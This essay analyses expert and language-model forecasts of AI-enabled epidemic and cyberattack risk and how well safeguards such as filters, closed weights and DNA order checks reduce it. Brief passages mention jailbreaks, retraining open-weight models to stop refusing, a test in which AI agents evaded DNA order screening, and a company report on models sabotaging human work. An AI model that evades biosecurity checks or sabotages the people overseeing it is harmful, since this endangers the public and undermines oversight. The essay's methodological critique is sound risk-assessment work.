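In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They first gave an unconditional estimate, then estimates that assumed language models had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. For two of those levels, they also gave estimates that assumed safeguards were in place. Of the 46 experts, 27 knew both laboratory biology and biosecurity, and most of the others knew only biosecurity.

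| What the experts supposed | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA synthesis | 0.4% |

Under the AI safeguards, developers had to keep the weights of their leading models private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Developers also had to defend these models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The other safeguard was a law in the major economies requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their customers and orders.

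In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and 0.1 points of that increase remain with the safeguards. The safeguards therefore remove 0.85/0.95, or about 89%, of the increase. But they remove only 68% of the total risk, since R(M)/R(0) is 0.4/1.25, or 32%. Someone who hears only the 89% figure may wrongly think that epidemics become nine times rarer.

The 89% figure also rests on the assumption that the safeguards reduce only the risk that AI adds. But checks on DNA orders would also stop some people who never use a language model. If the safeguards would cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.2% in a world without the new AI ability, then AI would still add 0.2 percentage points with the safeguards in place, and they would have removed 79% of its contribution instead of 89%. To test the assumption, analysts would have to ask respondents to estimate the risk with safeguards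 but without the new ability.

The 0.4% estimate assumes that no leading model has openly available weights. The institute includes this condition in its description of the scenario but omits it from its key findings, though it mentions the defences against jailbreaks and the checks on DNA orders there. The condition matters because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has them can retrain the model not to refuse. If a government passed the DNA law but didn't restrict open weights, the risk would probably be higher.

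The safeguards may also fail together. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, cites a test in which AI agents did better than the median human expert on tasks that included evading the checks on DNA orders. Suppose that 20% of would-be attackers get past an AI company's filters and that the DNA checks miss 20% of dangerous orders. If the two failures are independent, 4% of attackers get through both. But attackers who get past the filters can use the AI to help them evade the DNA checks. If half of them succeed, 10% get through both. An expert who judges each safeguard separately will miss this dependence, as with the two barriers that share a technician.

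### Why the medians may not describe any expert

The 89% comes from three medians, and a different expert may be in the middle each time. Suppose a panel had three members.

| | No conditions | AI ability | AI ability and safeguards | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 67% |
| Expert B | 0.05% | 1.25% | 0.3% | 79% |
| Expert C | 1% | 3% | 2% | 50% |
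| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 67% |

The medians of the first three columns match the published ones. Calculated from those medians, safeguards remove 89% of the increase. But none of the three experts expects safeguards to remove more than 79% of it, and the median expert expects 67%. A different panel with the same three medians could have a median expert who expects more than 89%.

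When the same experts answer every question, the difference between their mean estimates equals the mean of their individual differences. This isn't generally true of ratios, and a few pessimists can dominate the means. The simplest remedy is to calculate the effect of the safeguards from each expert's answers first, then publish the spread of those effects. This would also show whether experts disagree about the danger or about the safeguards, and the two disagreements call for different kinds of research.

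### A capability that arrived early

Most participants thought that AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached another of the listed abilities, good performance on long written questions about biological threats.

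If the experts' conditional forecasts are taken at face value, the risk for 2028 was now 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Nothing about the world had changed except what the experts knew about it. The 0.3% was never an estimate of the risk without AI, because it included whatever chance each expert gave to rapid progress. Take an expert who gave a 10% chance to AI matching the virologists in time, a risk of 1.5% if it did, and 0.3% overall. The risk if it did not, r, must satisfy

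0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × r = 0.3%

so r is about 0.17%. For this expert, the arrival of the ability multiplies the risk by five compared with the earlier forecast, and by nine compared with a world in which AI had fallen short.

Parry and colleagues ran a survey after these findings had come out. It asked a slightly broader question, and the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panels were different, and some of the later forecasters may not have known about the o3 result. But the conditional forecast of 1.5% was evidently a poor prediction of what informed people would believe once the condition came true.

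One possible reason is that experts infer other changes from a surprising condition. An expert who expects a result in the 2030s, and is told to suppose that it happens in early 2026, will probably imagine that AI has advanced faster in every way. Part of the rise to 1.5% would then reflect this imagined general advance and not the test. Another possible reason is that people think less of a test once a machine has passed it. They may be right to do so if passing shows only that answering questions about virology is easier than doing virology.

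Experts have given more consistent estimates when the condition concerns practical skill. Parry and colleagues asked for the risk if half of the novices in a future laboratory trial completed the core tasks, and the median estimate was 1.3%. The earlier panel gave a very similar estimate, 1.25%, for the risk if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because the same institute ran both surveys and some participants may have seen the earlier figures. Novices in the trial of mid-2025 models also fell far short of that level of skill.

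The experts estimated the effect of safeguards only for the two influenza scenarios, in which AI helped 10% or 50% of non-experts. AI had not shown that ability, and there is no matching estimate for the ability it did show. A regulator who wanted to know the residual risk given what AI could do by mid-2025 would have had to guess how far the 0.4% estimate applied. Surveys on fast-moving risks could reduce this problem by asking experts to estimate the effect of safeguards at every level of the hazard, including levels that most of them consider remote.

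### Mitigations defined in one sentence

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study. For every risk they knew about, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once under business as usual and once with "pragmatic mitigations". The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. The last column is the third divided by the second.

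| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 56% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 57% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 61% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 53% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 42% |

Engineered epidemics could come under either of the first two rows of the table. With the mitigations, the first three risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

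The mitigations were much less clearly defined. The researchers told experts to assume that organisations and governments "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". They kept the wording short because they worried that something more specific, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They report that six people who tested the survey beforehand took the phrase to mean realistic near-term measures. But they concede that experts may have imagined different packages of policies, which adds noise to the comparison between the two scenarios.

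The experts' written comments support this. One expert attributed much of the reduction in risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) to slower AI progress and to rules forcing laboratories to adopt basic security. Others discussed research into aligning AI with human values and keeping humans in command. Many people would not call slowing down AI pragmatic. Suppose one expert thinks of slower progress and expects a 20% risk to fall to 5%, while another thinks of filters on chatbots and expects it to fall to 18%. Their average is 11.5%, although neither expects a figure close to that and they may fully agree about what each measure would do.

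People in the pilot understood "pragmatic" to mean realistic, but they may not have had the same measures in mind. The researchers could have listed a few specific measures without needing a GDP figure, and the epidemic survey shows that experts can work with such a list. With 24 risks, though, they would have needed many lists, in a survey that already asked for hundreds of ratings.

The similarity of the reductions also suggests that experts weren't weighing particular measures. On a five-point scale of severity, the mean fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for every one of the 24 risks, from toxic content to the concentration of power. It would be surprising if realistic policies worked about equally well on all of them, so experts may have applied a general discount on the assumption that somebody would act. The researchers note that the probability of catastrophe fell furthest for the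 risks that started highest. They suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, that measures may already be under way, or that high figures may have more room to fall. Their design can't separate these explanations, and they didn't ask experts which mitigations would work.

Little criticism has been published so far. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a post by one of the researchers (Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they would hardly change, AI may only be associated with the risks rather than having increased them. Grilo's question is a good one because the threshold for catastrophe includes $100 billion in losses, and environmental damage or inequality could reach that scale without AI.

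Grilo's point also affects estimates of how well mitigations work. Suppose experts estimate a 20% risk, of which 8 percentage points would exist without AI. If measures aimed at AI halve the other 12 points, the total falls to 14%. The measures then seem to leave 70% of the risk, although they leave only half of the part they were meant to reduce.

One way to isolate AI's share of a risk is to ask about the same harm under different scenarios of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, forecasters considered many of the questions under such scenarios. The institute says that this partly identifies the additional risk from rapid progress. The identification is only partial because a world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways too.

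The two surveys' figures are not comparable because they cover different harms. An annual risk of 1.25% adds up to about 6% over five years, well below the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, but the 21% also covers computer crime, autonomous weapons and purely financial losses. The Delphi researchers say their figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. They also admit that their panelists are specialists without a record of accurate forecasts, and that some nominated themselves.

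A tenfold error in the estimate may not matter for some decisions. The researchers argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and they cite guidelines for dams. If the panel's 12% were ten times too high, the risk would still be about 0.24% a year, or 24 times an annual limit of 1 in 10,000. But an error of that size would obscure the difference between 21.5% and 12%, which is the study's only evidence of what mitigations achieve.

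### Risk models that experts fill in part by part

A study can also break the risk into parts and estimate each one, instead of asking experts for the whole. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with a simple model of attacks by lone terrorists, drawing on past cases, expert elicitation and the frequency of comparable events. The paper considers an AI system that raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. If a study of the other steps in an attack also found that the system helped significantly, the annual probability of an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

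That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the figure refers to the increase of 0.5 percentage points, the average epidemic in the model kills two million people. A question about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths treats an epidemic that kills two million people the same as one that kills just over 100,000, so the answers would not reflect a safeguard that made epidemics smaller without making them rarer.

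Experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median ranges, with high uncertainty. Their agreement with the epidemic survey is not independent evidence, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped run a survey for this work.

Two studies from 2025 apply the same approach to cyberattacks. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later repeated both, among others, with language models in *Scalable Delphi*. In one, Murray and colleagues told cybersecurity experts that an attacker without AI succeeds in developing a piece of malware 25% of the time. The experts then saw five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, they estimated the attacker's chance of success with a language model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. These estimates convert a model's test score into a probability of harm.

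Barrett and colleagues extended this to ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The quantities include the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage and the money lost. Experts received an estimate of what each quantity would be without language models and judged how it would change as language models improved.

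The starting figures in these risk models describe attacks on real organisations, so they already reflect the victims' ordinary defences, such as backups and staff training. They don't reflect the AI company's own safeguards, such as filters and account bans, because the experts assume that attackers can use an AI model of the stated ability. The result is therefore a residual risk with respect to the victims' defences, but an inherent risk with respect to the company's safeguards.

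An estimate can in principle include the company's safeguards. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $165,000 on average.

| | Groups | Success rate | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 5% | $8.3 million |
| AI without filters | 150 | 8% | $19.8 million |
| AI with filters that halve both increases | 125 | 6.5% | $13.4 million |

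The filters remove about 55% of the extra loss, rather than 50%, because the two increases multiply each other. Experts would have to estimate how much the filters reduce each increase, which depends on how criminals behave. Groups that the filters block may switch to a rival's model or an open-weight one. An estimate of the effect of one company's filters could then be accurate for that company's customers but far off for the number of attacks.

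Dividing a risk into steps also creates more chances to misread a question. The ransomware model lists the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the amount they pay, $550,000. Their product, $165,000, is the average payment per successful attack. When Lorenz and Fritz put these questions to language models, four of the five simulated experts on each panel gave the product instead of the amount paid by victims who pay. An analyst who fed such answers into the model would multiply by 30% twice and underestimate the loss by a factor of more than three. After Lorenz and Fritz stated explicitly that the amount applied only to victims who pay, one panel's answers came within 6% of the human median. Human experts seem to have understood the original wording, but the glaciologists who miscounted floating ice had a similar problem, and nobody could rerun their elicitation with clearer wording.

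### Language models as panellists

Risk models can contain hundreds of quantities, and a human panel takes months to judge a few. The Delphi study of AI risks used a language model to summarise experts' comments between rounds. *Scalable Delphi* also replaces the experts with language models. Each of five simulated panellists gets a profession, such as malware analyst or threat intelligence officer, and another copy of the model summarises their answers as facilitator.

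Nobody knows the true chance that a given criminal will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on something measurable. They removed one AI agent's score from a table of hacking test results and asked the panels to estimate it from the other scores and descriptions of the agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were typically off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining scores. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, which means the panels were using knowledge about the agents as well as patterns in the numbers.

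The comparison with people gave mixed results. On Murray and colleagues' questions, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the two human panels by 5 percentage points on average, while the human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. On the ransomware questions, the language models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers.

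Estimates for the ice sheets also diverged. For 2050 under the higher-warming scenario, both models gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm from the glaciologists. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz observe that models and people agree best near known starting points and diverge on distant extrapolations, where the estimates are most needed.

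Panels can easily agree when their answers stay near a given starting point. If the questionnaire gives a 25% success rate for attackers without AI, anyone who adjusts it slightly for a weak AI model will answer about 30%. Agreement also doesn't show that either panel is right, since the models learned from much the same literature as the experts. If that literature exaggerates how well DNA checks work, both panels will overestimate the protection they provide. And where two human panels differ by 16.6 points, a model that matches one necessarily disagrees with the other.

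Simulated experts that run on the same model also tend to agree, so five of them should not be counted as five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, panellists with different professions but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after seeing the summary. Panellists with the same profession but different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Most of the disagreement is therefore between models, and running more personas on one model would narrow the apparent uncertainty without adding information. The panellists' own ranges contained the true scores in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models.

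None of these tests involved a safeguard. They show that language models can predict how well an AI agent performs on a hacking test, which measures the hazard, but not whether the models can judge how much a filter or a DNA check reduces harm. Good forecasts of economics trials are probably more relevant evidence of that ability than good forecasts of hacking scores.

The method has an advantage for estimating residual risk that human panels lack, because a language model can estimate the risk with a safeguard in one conversation and without it in another, with no memory of its earlier answer. People asked for both figures tend to exaggerate the difference, and splitting a small human panel in half leaves too much chance variation. An analyst could also remove one safeguard at a time from the briefing and repeat the exercise hundreds of times. Lorenz and Fritz did something similar for the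 ice sheets, where adding observations from after 2018 lowered one model's medians by 11% to 28%. The differences would show the model's assumptions about how the safeguards work, and human experts or trials could then check the most important differences.

### Residual risk in AI rules and company reports

Regulators have started to ask AI companies about the risk that remains after mitigations, though not necessarily for a number. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of several large-scale risks, including help with biological weapons. They then decide whether each residual risk is acceptable, and if it is not, they add mitigations and assess it again. But the code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as in percentages, and it suggests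 consulting a panel of experts as only one of the ways to gather evidence. Members of one advisory committee differed by four orders of magnitude over the meaning of "likely", so two companies could report the same "moderate" risk and mean very different things.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated each model's risk before and after mitigation on a scale from low to critical. The company would release a model only if its rating after mitigation was medium or lower. In 2025, OpenAI replaced the paired ratings with capability thresholds and required safeguards for models that crossed them. In a pilot report that year on the risk that its models might sabotage human work, Anthropic argued from evidence, including its own monitoring, that the risk was very low but not negligible. Neither company used probabilities from a panel to describe the risk that remained after mitigation.

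A company can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs safeguards, but not to judge whether they are good enough. Suppose a regulator would tolerate an annual epidemic risk of 0.5%. A model that lets half of non-experts make influenza virus would cross any sensible threshold, and the company would add its filters. The median estimate in the epidemic survey puts the remaining risk at 0.4%, which would be acceptable. Expert C in the invented panel above expects the same safeguards to leave a risk of 2%, which is four times the limit.
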